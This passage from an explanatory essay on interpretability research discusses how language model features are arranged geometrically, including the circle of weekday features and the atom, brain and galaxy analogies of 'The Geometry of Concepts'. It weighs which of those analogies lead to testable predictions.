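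These shapes also depend on the features being equally common, equally important and independent. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features change the arrangement. In large language models, single units often respond to unrelated things, as superposition predicts, but there is little evidence of exact polytopes. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels and colleagues (2024) found the days of the week arranged in a circle. But the days are in calendar order, while seven independent features in the toy model could form a heptagon in any order. The circle probably reflects how the days are related, as the helix does for numbers, and not just a shortage of dimensions.

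### Atoms, brains and galaxies

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) uses bolder comparisons. It describes at three scales the directions of features that sparse autoencoders found in a language model, and compares these scales to atoms, brains and galaxies.

At the smallest scale, Li and colleagues looked for "crystals", in which pairs of related concepts form parallelograms. If "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" form one, then the step from "man" to "woman" should also lead from "king" to "queen". They found that such patterns became clearer when they removed distracting directions, such as one for word length. The prediction about matching steps is testable, but it comes from the parallelogram and doesn't depend on the analogy with atoms.

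The brain comparison refers to "lobes" of features that point in similar directions and tend to be active in the same texts, such as those for mathematics and code. Li and colleagues checked that this clustering was stronger than chance. The comparison also suggests testing what happens when the mathematics and code features are deleted. Damage to part of a brain can impair one ability and spare others, so if the lobes are functional in the same sense, the deletion should impair mathematics and coding much more than other abilities. It would also help to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, because Heap and colleagues found easily described features even in such networks.

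At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured how widely the features spread in each direction. The spread falls roughly as a power law from the widest direction to the narrowest, most steeply in the middle layers. This is informative because a feature cloud of equal width in every direction would not have this pattern. But galaxies get their shape largely from gravity, and the comparison to a galaxy includes no counterpart to gravity in the model and adds no predictions.
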